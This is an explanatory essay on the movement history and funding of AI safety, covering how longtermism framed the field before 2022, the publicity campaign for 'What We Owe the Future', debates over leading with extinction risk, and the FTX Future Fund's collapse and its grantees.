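# How AI safety separated itself from longtermism after What We Owe the Future and FTX

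## Longtermism, effective altruism and AI safety before August 2022

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of its early money and many of its people came from effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford around 2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. By 2022 the movement usually called the motive for its AI work longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, presented that view to a general audience in his book *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. Three months later the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was funding a good deal of longtermist work, collapsed in fraud. Over the next few years many funders, organisations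 and individuals in AI safety stopped presenting their cause as longtermist. Some may have changed their views, while others may have changed only how they described their work, and telling which requires a fairly exact picture of the field in mid-2022.

An existential risk (or "x-risk") is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. For example, a pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt and, a century later, the world was as rich and free as before. Someone who counts only the people now alive will think extinction about ten times worse than this pandemic. A longtermist will think it far more than ten times worse, because extinction also prevents all future generations from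 existing.

### The longtermist argument

The argument has three steps.

1. Future people matter morally. A child who falls ill in 300 years' time suffers as much as one who falls ill today.
2. There could be very many of them. Unless humanity dies out early, most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born.
3. People alive now can predictably affect whether those future people exist and how well their lives go.

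Longtermists usually express the second step as an expected number, meaning the sum of each possible number of people multiplied by its probability. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Even if humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, with ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion.

The third step is weaker. It requires an action today whose effects we can foresee a thousand years from now, and few actions seem to qualify. Preventing extinction is the obvious candidate, because extinction is permanent. But choosing it raises doubts about the first step again, because some philosophers hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist cannot lose anything.

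In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend the much more demanding claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. A person who accepted strong longtermism would rank the available options by their expected effects on the very long run and treat short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers" among the top options.

MacAskill had to decide which of the two claims should own the word. When he proposed "longtermism" in October 2017 he gave it the strong meaning. In 2019 he moved it to the weak one, and he was candid about why. He expected most people to find the weak claim attractive, policymakers and business leaders included, whereas even supporters of the strong claim tend to find it counterintuitive. And a public that treated the long-run future as one important priority among several would already do most of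 what he hoped for. His model was environmentalism, which asks people to protect the environment without claiming that nothing else matters as much. (He did hold one line. Economists often discount future welfare by something like 1.5% a year simply because it comes later. At that rate a life a thousand years from now counts for about a three-millionth of a life today, and MacAskill wanted a definition that ruled this out.)

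In *Selling "longtermism"*, the critic Émile Torres (2022) reads the 2019 choice as marketing: MacAskill thought the strong claim was probably right but promoted the weak one. Torres is correct that public appeal was the main reason MacAskill gave. But anyone who accepts the strong claim also accepts the weak one, so MacAskill was not promoting something he disbelieved. An awkward result of the choice is that a person who "drops longtermism" may be giving up either claim, and people seldom say which.

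If dangerous AI was a long way off and would probably never arrive, the case for funding AI safety depended on counting future people. Suppose $100 million of research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the research would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, so a donor who could save a life for $5,000 through a health charity should give to the charity. If the 100 trillion future people are counted too, the same research would save about 100 million lives in expectation, at about a dollar each.

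Arguments like this also put people off. *We should say more than "x-risk is high"* includes the complaint that longtermism is bad marketing for AI safety, partly because outsiders mock the idea that a 0.0001% chance of disaster should make everyone drop everything else. To them it sounds like "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a victim to hand over his wallet by offering a tiny chance of an astronomically large reward.

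The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and by 2022 many people in the field had stopped believing anything like it. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a long profile that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours published that August, Benjamin Hilton guessed at a 10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years. He added that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. If the risk is that large, research might plausibly lower it by one part in ten thousand instead of one in a million, and it would then beat the health charity even counting only people alive today.

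The case for separating AI safety from longtermism was in print before FTX collapsed, some of it from MacAskill, longtermism's chief advocate. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, published in April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) observed that "long-termism" was taking up a growing share of effective altruism's branding, and pointed to the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book. Alexander preferred to talk about existential risk, so that critics would argue about whether everyone is likely to die soon rather than whether anyone can foresee an action's effects on the year 30,000. The newsletter Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* took the same position in August 2022. MacAskill had already acknowledged in 2019 that a person who thinks extinction likely this century could make reducing that risk a priority for the sake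 of the present generation.

### Who paid for AI safety in mid-2022

Spending on AI safety was small compared with the fortunes committed to effective altruism. *Is effective altruism growing?* estimated in July 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes and were giving away around $420 million a year, about 1% of the total. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) broke down the giving for 2019, warning that the numbers were extremely rough. Global health received $185 million, or 44%, while potential risks from AI received $40 million, or 10%, about the same as biosecurity. Labour was distributed differently, with 18% of the most engaged members' work going to AI and 6% to global poverty. Hilton estimated worldwide spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020.

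The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its interest in AI predates the word longtermism. In early 2015 Open Philanthropy listed AI under "global catastrophic risks", and ranked such risks by how likely they were to cause massive disruption to civilization in the next century and by how much useful work had no funding yet. The ranking criteria did not explicitly include future generations.

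By 2022, Open Philanthropy had put AI safety under a new heading, "Longtermism". In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, its two chief executives, Karnofsky and Berger (2022), described two portfolios, "Global Health and Wellbeing" and "Longtermism". They defined the second, which Holden Karnofsky led, as work "to raise the probability of a very long-lasting and positive future". Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* put the longtermist share at roughly 30% of everything Open Philanthropy had given through 2022. The organisation recommended more than $650 million in grants that year.

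Open Philanthropy's grants database listed "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as a subdivision of "Longtermism", which confused people who were trying to count AI funding. *Historical EA funding data*, a public tally from mid-2022, drew on a downloaded copy of the database that kept only one of the two tags. A reader concluded that Open Philanthropy had given AI just $1.8 million so far that year. The compiler explained that a single AI grant from March, worth over $13 million, appeared in the file only as "Longtermism".

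The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". Its first report on its grants, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022), lists $132 million in grants and investments, including $20 million for AI and $34 million for effective altruism itself. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, puts the fund's AI safety total at about $32 million by August 2022. That total, reached in about six months, is nearly two thirds of Hilton's worldwide figure for 2020. The combined fortunes of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and of Moskovitz and Tuna brought the money tied to effective altruism to a peak of close to $50 billion in mid-2022, according to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*. Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX also led a $580 million investment round in the AI company Anthropic.

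Other funders were smaller or harder to classify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the programmer Jaan Tallinn, has given AI safety about $53 million since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants to individuals and got around 40% of its income in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, so the funders were not fully independent of one another. AI companies also paid for their own safety work. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture would cost $32 million a year as charities, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. That money did not come from longtermist grantmakers' budgets, although the companies' investors and longtermist funders sometimes overlapped.

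AI safety overlapped almost completely with longtermism among careers advisers and student groups. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which steered readers towards AI safety as one of the world's most pressing problems. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* (2022) records a $3 million grant in June 2022 for advertising alone, and Berger listed the organisation's funding under "effective altruism community growth (with a focus on longtermism)". Open Philanthropy also invited applications from organisers of university groups devoted to effective altruism, longtermism, rationality or related causes. The standard introductory course at such groups devoted three of its five sections on causes to longtermism, and students who came to AI safety this way had normally encountered longtermism first.

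Research groups were more mixed. Hilton estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on AI-related existential risk (his 90% interval ran from 100 to 1,500). When a reader asked why there were so few, he answered that AI safety had been so neglected elsewhere that effective altruists had probably started any organisation in the field, which made AI safety "a subset of EA rather than the other way round". This overlap partly reflects his definition of the field, which left out work on AI ethics and on lesser harms, where effective altruists were scarce. Organisations that received longtermist grants were also not necessarily longtermist themselves. Open Philanthropy's AI money went to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory close to the movement, but also to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

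In a 2020 survey, leaders of effective altruism wanted about 10% of resources to go to "broad longtermist work", such as improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours put the actual share at 1% at most, and knew of no donor giving this work more than $1 million a year. Nearly all the money labelled longtermist was going to AI, pandemics and a few other specific dangers, any of which could kill people already alive. The Future Fund widened the range slightly in 2022, giving $3 million to "values and reflective processes" and less than $1 million to the governance of outer space.

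### Telling a change of substance from a change of label

A change of substance alters an organisation's reasons, spending, recruitment or decisions, while a change of label alters only its names and public wording. Five tests help to tell them apart.

1. Stated reasons. Set the organisation's old argument for its work beside the new one and compare them premise by premise. The reasons have changed if a premise has disappeared or a new one has come in, for instance if the number of future people no longer plays any part. They have not changed if "future generations" now stands where "longtermism" used to. Because stated reasons consist of words, they are the weakest evidence of the five, and they count as substance on their own only if the organisation gives the same reasons to insiders as to the public.

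2. What is funded. Compare the share of the budget that each field and each kind of recipient gets, over at least a year on either side of the change. A larger total shows nothing by itself, since the funder may just have grown richer. Moving the same grants to a new heading is a change of label.

3. Who is recruited, and on what grounds. An organisation can seek out different people, or can lead with a different argument. One such argument is x-risk-first outreach, which means recruiting people by arguing that existential risks are large and near, without first arguing for effective altruism or longtermism. A switch to it is a change of substance even if the recruiters believe exactly what they believed before, because what newcomers must accept in order to join is different.

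4. Which decisions would change if longtermism were false. "False" here means that even the weak claim fails, so that people living centuries from now get no special priority. Go through the organisation's decisions and ask of each whether it would still be the best choice. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that the ranking of at least some existential risks as a top priority would survive. Work on trajectory change, meaning a lasting improvement or worsening of the future other than by preventing extinction, is much harder to defend on those terms. If an organisation used to make decisions that needed longtermism and has stopped, the change is one of substance. If it goes on making them without the word, it has changed a label. The same holds if it never made any, since the word was then doing no work to begin with.

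5. The date relative to November 2022, when FTX collapsed. The date that counts is that of the decision, where anyone has disclosed it, and otherwise that of the announcement. This test bears on the cause of a change and leaves open whether the change was one of substance. An organisation that made its decision before the collapse was not reacting to it. A later decision may have been a reaction, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so the calendar alone cannot separate embarrassment about FTX from alarm about AI.

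## The publicity campaign for What We Owe the Future

According to The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations*, MacAskill started *What We Owe the Future* in 2017 and worked on it full-time from 2020. Oneworld won the British rights in a contested auction and made it a "superlead" title, one of the few books a publisher promotes hardest in a season. On 16 August 2022, the day of the American launch, MacAskill posted an account of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He named nine people who had worked on the book and said that his team had done more work in total than he had. Abie Rohrig had joined after the text was finished to run the publicity. An outside firm, Riot Communications, also ran a PR campaign, which included commissioning fiction writers to imagine a happy future.

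### Placements, cost and sales

The campaign started with effective altruists. *What We Owe The Future EA April pre order campaign*, a page for members, offered people who ordered the book months early a chance to talk to MacAskill over Zoom. Early orders persuade booksellers to stock more copies and count towards first-week sales, which helps a book reach the bestseller lists. *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, the organisers' notice to the movement, advised anyone whose followers were mostly outside it to wait until closer to publication before promoting the book, and gave a contact for orders of 20 copies or more. Scott Alexander ordered his copy in March and forgot about it until it arrived. He wrote in *Book Review* (2022) that he read it partly out of a perverse urge to check that there were real words inside.

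Some members of the effective altruism movement disliked how hard its own institutions were promoting the book. At a London conference in 2022, the organisers emailed every attendee about it and handed out bookmarks for it with the passes. One attendee concluded that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the main conferences, was trying to push longtermism on people, and wondered whether a book on animal farming would have got the same help. Another member replied that MacAskill was a founder of the movement and that the organisers would have promoted a book by him on any subject. That may well be true, but it would not have reassured people who worked on global health or animals, some of whom already felt that effective altruism tolerated only longtermist views.

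On 5 August, the *New York Times* published "The Case for Longtermism", an essay adapted from the book, online, and that weekend it led the paper's Sunday opinion section. By 10 August, the *New Yorker* had published "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism", a long profile by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, and Vox had published a history of the movement by Dylan Matthews. TIME ran its cover story on effective altruism on 10 August. TW123 (2022), in *Cover story on EA in Time magazine*, was pleased that the TIME journalist had found the movement through 80,000 Hours and had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income. Elon Musk also recommended the book in a tweet, quoted in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, and called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

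MacAskill also gave many interviews. He recorded Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022) with the economist Tyler Cowen on 7 July. His conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Making Sense's *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022), came out on 14 August, and the next day 80,000 Hours released a nearly three-hour interview, *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022). On 27 September he appeared on *The Daily Show*, which *William MacAskill The Daily Show* (2022) described as the most prominent American television programme yet to host an effective altruist. The Atlantic's *Effective altruism's philosopher king just wants to be practical* (2022) followed two days later. Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run* called this "the splashiest arrival of a philosophy book in recent memory".

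Much of the coverage was about effective altruism in general. The *New Yorker* named the movement in its headline, and on *The Daily Show* MacAskill talked about effective charities and billionaire donors as well as people not yet born. Someone new to these ideas in August 2022 would have learned about longtermism, effective altruism and MacAskill together, and about AI safety as part of the same movement.

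Nobody has published a reliable total cost for the campaign. The $10 million figure that circulates comes from Torres (2022), in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*. Elsewhere Torres attributes it to an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who said that MacAskill's team had floated $10 million as a ceiling, partly with Dustin Moskovitz's money, and that one of several PR firms was charging $12,000 a month. A proposed ceiling doesn't show how much the team spent. Ten firms at that rate would have cost $720,000 over six months. Torres's article also accused MacAskill of thanking experts he had never consulted. His team answered that it had contacted all five, but that one had no time to advise and was left in the acknowledgements by mistake. *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* protested that the accusation amounted to a charge of research misconduct. This dispute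 doesn't refute the budget figure, but it is a reason not to rely on Torres alone for it.

The recorded spending is far smaller. Open Philanthropy gave $80,500 for an essay contest about the book and $75,617 to reimburse student groups that bought copies, with a companion grant in Britain. Excluding the British grant, that is about $156,000, four times the $38,350 Open Philanthropy had spent promoting *The Precipice*, an earlier book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. The true total must be higher, since these grants don't cover the PR firms or the staff.

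The book was number 52 on Amazon's bestseller list on launch day. It then reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for hardcover non-fiction, with a dagger to show that some shops had reported bulk orders. A member of the campaign explained that university reading groups and the hosts of a couple of events had bought many copies at once, and that the campaign had wanted early sales so that the publisher would print enough. Copies of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, had run short at its launch. Bulk purchases were "a minority of sales", which could mean any share below half. The publishers do not seem to have released a sales figure.

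It is harder to say whether the public learned what longtermism was, because there seems to be no survey from before and after the campaign. Two readers offered anecdotes, but these concerned effective altruism rather than longtermism. A student organiser who replied to TW123 had asked people outside a dining hall whether they had heard of effective altruism, and fewer than one in ten had. Another reader reported that two acquaintances had suddenly got in touch to ask about it.

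### What the book says about AI

*What We Owe the Future* explains only part of why so many effective altruists worried about AI. In the summary of the book on his website, MacAskill warns that AI "could lock us into a perpetual dystopia" and that man-made pandemics "could consign us to oblivion". He thus presents pandemics as an extinction risk and AI mainly as a risk of value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the world more or less forever. Dictators die and their successors drift away from the founder's ideas, but software does not age and can copy itself exactly, so a regime that relied on AI to enforce its rule might never lose power. MacAskill told The Bookseller that history is like molten glass, which a glass-blower can shape only until it cools. In the same interview he named the use of AI for totalitarian ends as perhaps the most pressing concern for longtermism.

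That danger comes from people who control AI and use it badly. Most AI safety researchers were mainly concerned that nobody would control it, and MacAskill acknowledged that this risk takes up only a small part of the book. But in a reply to Alexander's April post, *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, he agreed with the median person working on existential risk that the large majority of it comes from AI.

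MacAskill gave two reasons on the EA Forum for not saying in the book which risks matter most. First, he wrote most of the chapters for readers who think it's crazy that anyone could improve the long-term future, and he wanted to show them that there are many ways to do it. Ranking those ways would have taken several more books, including one just on how large the risk from AI is. Second, he wanted the book to last, and priorities might well change within a few years.

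MacAskill was also less worried about AI than many people in the field. He expected AI systems to help a lot with safety research, and he expected governments to slow down a frightening technology, as he thought they usually do. He doubted that human-level AI was very near or that it would become vastly superhuman almost overnight, though he thought both were possible and that much of the risk lay in those scenarios. He was also unconvinced that making AI share human goals is extremely hard. He therefore had less reason to make AI the focus of the campaign than someone who expected it to kill them.

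### The case for leading with extinction

Early in 2022 Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, published a Forum post called *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He argued that two claims justify most of what effective altruists ask of people: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics, including engineered ones, have at least a 0.1% chance. (His own estimate for AI was 10–20%.) He thought anyone who accepts either claim has a strong reason to think about working on the problem, whatever they believe about people in the distant future.

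Nanda himself doubted total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. He gave people alive today more weight than people in the distant future, and he did not really think of himself as a longtermist. He still worked full-time on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and he found no important way that his moral disagreements with longtermists changed what he should do.

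Nanda's complaint was about introductory talks and courses. He argued that the two claims are strange enough and that every further premise risks losing the listener, so it is a waste to begin with a contested one from moral philosophy. He would begin instead with people who had changed the world, such as Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield wheat turned India and Pakistan into grain exporters. He would then ask which new technologies might matter as much, and arrive at AI and synthetic biology. For AI, he would point out that humanity is trying to build a second intelligent species, and that gorillas now survive essentially because humans let them.

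Nanda acknowledged that people who join because of a conclusion may never learn the method that produced it. If effective altruism had started out as a movement only against global poverty, it might never have noticed AI, and a movement founded on AI and pandemics might miss whatever problem comes next. His critics on the Forum added that a 1% risk is not enough by itself, because a recruit also needs a plausible way of reducing it, and many people in the field think that careless work makes matters worse. Others pointed out that someone who works on factory farming already has an important, neglected problem. Persuading that person to switch requires showing that AI is more important, and longtermism may be needed to show that. Nanda replied that such disagreements matter only to people who already accept the facts about AI, so they belong later in the conversation.

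Alexander made much the same argument in April, and apologised for "accidentally plagiarizing" Nanda when a reader pointed out the similarity. He added a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052. Someone under 50 could therefore die of badly designed AI, along with everyone they know. Alexander thought it perverse to open a conversation about this by asking the listener to care equally about descendants in the year 30,000.

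Alexander then looked for cases in which longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" would act differently. He found a few, such as work to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year or to shift a civilisation's values gradually, but noticed that the longtermists he knew rarely did such work unless it also had effects sooner. He also gave a numerical example. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain is worth 100 million lives, and so is preventing a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people. A short-termist would be indifferent between the two, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war, because it could also stop all later generations from existing. But nobody can ever be certain of rescuing a billion people from poverty, and Alexander admitted that he had included that option only to make the numbers equal.

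Some readers thought he had missed real differences. Bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilisation look like poor value unless the death of the last 1% of humanity is far worse than the death of the 1% before them, which is a longtermist view.

Alexander exempted philosophers from his advice. He wrote that if longtermism really motivates them, they should say so and not let public relations stop them. The exemption fits MacAskill fairly well, but it doesn't extend to a movement that asks all its members to help make a philosopher's book its main introduction to the public.

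### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied to Alexander shortly before the launch, and linked to the reply in his launch-day post for anyone who wanted the message reduced to "holy shit, x-risk". He thought the x-risk argument was a good one, but did not see why it should exclude the longtermist one. He proposed promoting both ideas to see which caught on, since it is very hard to predict without testing them what will appeal to whom.

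MacAskill did have some evidence. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, had tested messages on the educated public. The three that did best were an argument from the recent pandemic for preparing against threats to humanity's long-term future, a warning that one's children or grandchildren would quite likely face some such disaster, and a message about a good future for "the children of their children". "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" also did better than "existential risk" as names. When the researchers asked which dangers governments should prepare for, AI came last out of about ten, though MacAskill did not emphasize that result. He had also seen people on Twitter dismiss AI risk as a hobby of technology enthusiasts or a doomsday cult. He thought most existential risk came from AI, so "holy shit, x-risk" would in practice mean "holy shit, AI risk".

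The tests do not favour longtermism as clearly as he suggested. One reader replied that two of the three winning messages are mostly about risk. None mentions AI. Two look no further ahead than the next few generations, and the one about humanity's "long-term future" doesn't specify how long that is, so the tests provide little evidence of how people react to a million-year view. They do suggest that a vague danger to their grandchildren persuades people more easily than either camp's actual beliefs.

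MacAskill's other argument was about what happens to a movement that promotes a means instead of its goal. People who hear that they should eat less meat for their health may swap beef for chicken, which is worse for animals because a chicken yields so much less meat than a cow. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s went on opposing it when it had become one of the best sources of clean energy. He could see three ways for "holy shit, x-risk" to go wrong like this:

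- Its recruits would neglect dangers other than extinction. Humanity might learn to control AI and then use it to lock in bad values, which MacAskill thought could account for a large share of what the future stands to lose.
- Recruits who care only about the present generation might decide that AI's benefits to them, perhaps including immortality, were worth a small risk of extinction, and push for faster progress.
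- AI progress might slow down for ten years. The recruits would drift off, and the people who had raised the alarm would look foolish.

The feared slowdown did not happen. The other two worries have held up better, and the one about bad values matters most for judging whether anybody later abandoned longtermism in substance. A funder who cares only about extinction and a funder who cares about the whole future will both pay for research on keeping AI under control, but they will disagree over what people do with AI that they can control. MacAskill called the practical agreement between longtermists and others "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as soon as more money or new evidence arrived.

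Nanda replied that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so asking them to accept longtermism first can only make recruitment harder. He had hardly ever met anyone who believed those arguments but declined to help because they didn't care about future people. He feared that people who agreed about the danger would instead be put off by talk of 10<sup>30</sup> future people. He also doubted that slow changes in public values would matter much if transformative AI was less than 20 years away. He limited his argument to recruiting people for careers in AI safety, and acknowledged that longtermism might still lead people to the field, because those who came for the philosophy would make friends who worried about AI.

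Another reader of Alexander's post found a gap in Nanda's argument. Longtermism adds a premise, but it also allows the premise about AI to be weaker. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe over 30 years is enough to make AI a top priority if the future counts for a great deal, but the chance probably has to be 1% or more if only the present counts. The reader thought the published arguments for such high figures were brittle, and his own estimate rested on years of work on the subject that he could not pass on in a few paragraphs. So in 2022 a recruiter could ask for an unusual moral view or an unusual belief about technology, and the better choice depended on which the listener found easier to accept. One person who often spoke to newcomers said that newcomers took the philosophy seriously more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally. Anything that made the danger more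 believable would strengthen Nanda's argument.

### The charge of marketing

MacAskill judged the early reception to be mostly positive. The hostile reactions he noticed focused less on longtermism itself than on Musk's endorsement, the movement's ties to billionaires and the usual objections to utilitarianism. Later critics criticised longtermism directly. Crary (2023) accused it of diverting effective altruism from the suffering of people and animals now alive, and called its sins "more ominous" than those of the wider movement. Matthew Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, was sympathetic to work on existential risk but thought the philosophy repelled people. In an example quoted by Ball (2022) in *More Longtermism*, he said a certain kind of longtermist would have to favour killing half of humanity if it would cut the chance of extinction from climate change from 0.001% to 0.0001%.

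Torres attacked the campaign in Salon on 10 September, accusing longtermists of disguising a radical doctrine as a mild one. The main evidence was MacAskill's choice of the weak definition of longtermism in 2019. Torres was right about the motive for that choice, since MacAskill had said he wanted a claim with public appeal.

By 2022 he was explaining the choice differently. He told Alexander that he was more confident of the weak claim, and that it gets "almost all the value" because strong longtermism usually recommends the same actions at present. A weaker claim is always at least as likely to be true as a stronger one, so the first reason would support promoting almost any weaker claim and explains less about this choice than it seems to. The second reason is strategic, much like those of 2019.

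The accusation of disguise is weaker. MacAskill published his reasoning under his own name on the Forum, which anyone can read, and he and Hilary Greaves defended the strong claim in a public paper. Torres answers that the Forum is where effective altruists talk to each other, and it is true that few readers of TIME would have looked there. But the charge also fits badly with the views of Nanda and Alexander, who thought longtermism was poor marketing. MacAskill told Alexander that he preferred it because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed, and that it was not obvious to him which message would appeal more to the public.

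Torres's criticism of what the book leaves out is better supported. Greaves and MacAskill had written in 2021 that the Milky Way could hold some 10<sup>45</sup> digital people, conscious beings living in computer simulations. The book never mentions this number, which is more than a million trillion trillion times the 80 trillion future people that The Bookseller quoted from it. That smaller figure assumes today's population and a million more years. When a Reddit user asked about the omission, MacAskill called the subject "really important" and said he had run out of space. Torres suspects that he feared it would sound too weird. There is no direct evidence for this, but Alexander had noticed a similar omission. He noted in his review that the book stops "for some reason" at 50 quadrillion future people, when settling other galaxies could add many more zeros.

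Popular books normally leave out the strangest part of the writer's view. *Democracy Journal*'s reviewer questioned this practice, asking what to make of a philosopher who bends an argument to keep it palatable, and whether philosophers should be salespeople at all. The omissions in *What We Owe the Future* were awkward for AI safety because the book left out digital people, who make longtermism look most extreme, but also gave little room to AI takeover, which many of MacAskill's colleagues thought was the most urgent reason to act.

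### Seven months before FTX

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued in a podcast that the case for reducing such risks does not need longtermism. Nanda published his post later, and Alexander published his on 6 April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. In *#1*, the first issue of their newsletter about longtermism, van der Merwe and Stafforini reported Alexander's worry that the word might be a worse brand than "existential risk" without being a worse philosophy. *Against "longtermist" as an identity* appeared on the Forum in May and *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* in July. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, took up the same question in a memo that year.

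These people's reasons were that AI seemed close and that the philosophy put listeners off. They could not have been reacting to the FTX fraud, because nobody had discovered it yet. An organisation that dropped the word "longtermism" in 2023 could have done so for the same two reasons, even if the scandal had never happened.

But in 2022 the argument was still among individuals, about how to talk to newcomers, while institutions were promoting longtermism. They bought copies of the book for students, promoted it at a conference and, the month it launched, opened a Longtermism Fund to which MacAskill could direct readers who asked where to donate.

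The publicity campaign also tied longtermism to MacAskill personally. On launch day, a reader asked him to what extent he saw himself as a representative of the movement rather than an independent scholar. He replied that he represented only himself, but knew that other people saw him differently and that the magazine profiles would probably make this worse. He added that he didn't know what to do about it.

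## The collapse of FTX and its effect on AI safety

FTX was Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, where people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. He also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which lost heavily on its bets, and he covered the losses with billions of dollars that FTX's customers had deposited. In early November 2022 customers began to doubt that their money was still there and rushed to withdraw it. FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy along with Alameda. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for the fraud.

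FTX's customers eventually recovered far more than expected. A court approved full repayment in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and by September 2025 some creditors were due up to 120% of their claims, according to Blockworks' *FTX Recovery Trust to distribute ~$1.6B in September payout*. Claims were valued at November 2022 prices, so customers who had held bitcoin still missed its later rise. But AI safety groups had to decide what to do with FTX's grants in the winter of 2022, when many customers seemed to have lost their savings for good.

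### The Future Fund's money

The FTX Future Fund was the longtermist branch of Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and could give up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who all later pleaded guilty to fraud. Nick Beckstead ran the fund and MacAskill advised it. The announcement listed both on a team of four, with Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined a few months later.

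The fund wanted to test how quickly a small team could give away a lot of money. It gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. It checked their choices for conflicts of interest and possible harms, and typically approved them within 72 hours. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in June that regrantors had chosen 60 of its 76 AI grants, which accounted for $11 million of the $20 million it had committed to AI. The largest of these was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Others paid for a student's living costs or a summer course in machine learning. The fund's own staff had awarded $73 million by then, most of it outside AI.

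Published totals for the fund range from about $130 million to $210 million, mainly because they count different things. The June total of $132 million included both the staff's grants and the regrantors'. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports that by 1 September the staff had committed over $160 million and regrantors over $50 million more, so a total of $160 million leaves out the regrantors. All these figures are commitments, some payable over several years, so the fund had paid out less than any of them when it closed.

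AI had received about 15% of the money by June, and the later estimate of $32 million for AI safety is a similar share of $210 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the source of that estimate, warns that it may be too high if many of the grants went unpaid. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* repeats a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of this was FTX's investment in Anthropic.

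Fortune (2022) reported that the whole team resigned on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that paid for their work. They expected the fund to break many of its promises to grantees.

### What happened to the grantees

Grantees lost any promised money that had not yet arrived. American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, describes researchers at leading universities who never received their grants and others who were trying to return theirs before a court could order them to. The lawyers who manage a bankrupt company's estate can demand back money the company gave away before it failed, to share among its creditors. A charity can owe the money even if it knew nothing about the fraud and has already spent the grant.

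The Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping advanced AI systems honest and under human control, had the easiest decision because it had spent little of its $1.25 million FTX grant and had other supporters willing to replace the money. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that the center would set aside the full amount until it could work out how to return it. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a general grant of the same amount in November 2022, which looks like a replacement. The center had reserved the right to change its mind if FTX's customers got all their money back, but it returned the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs.

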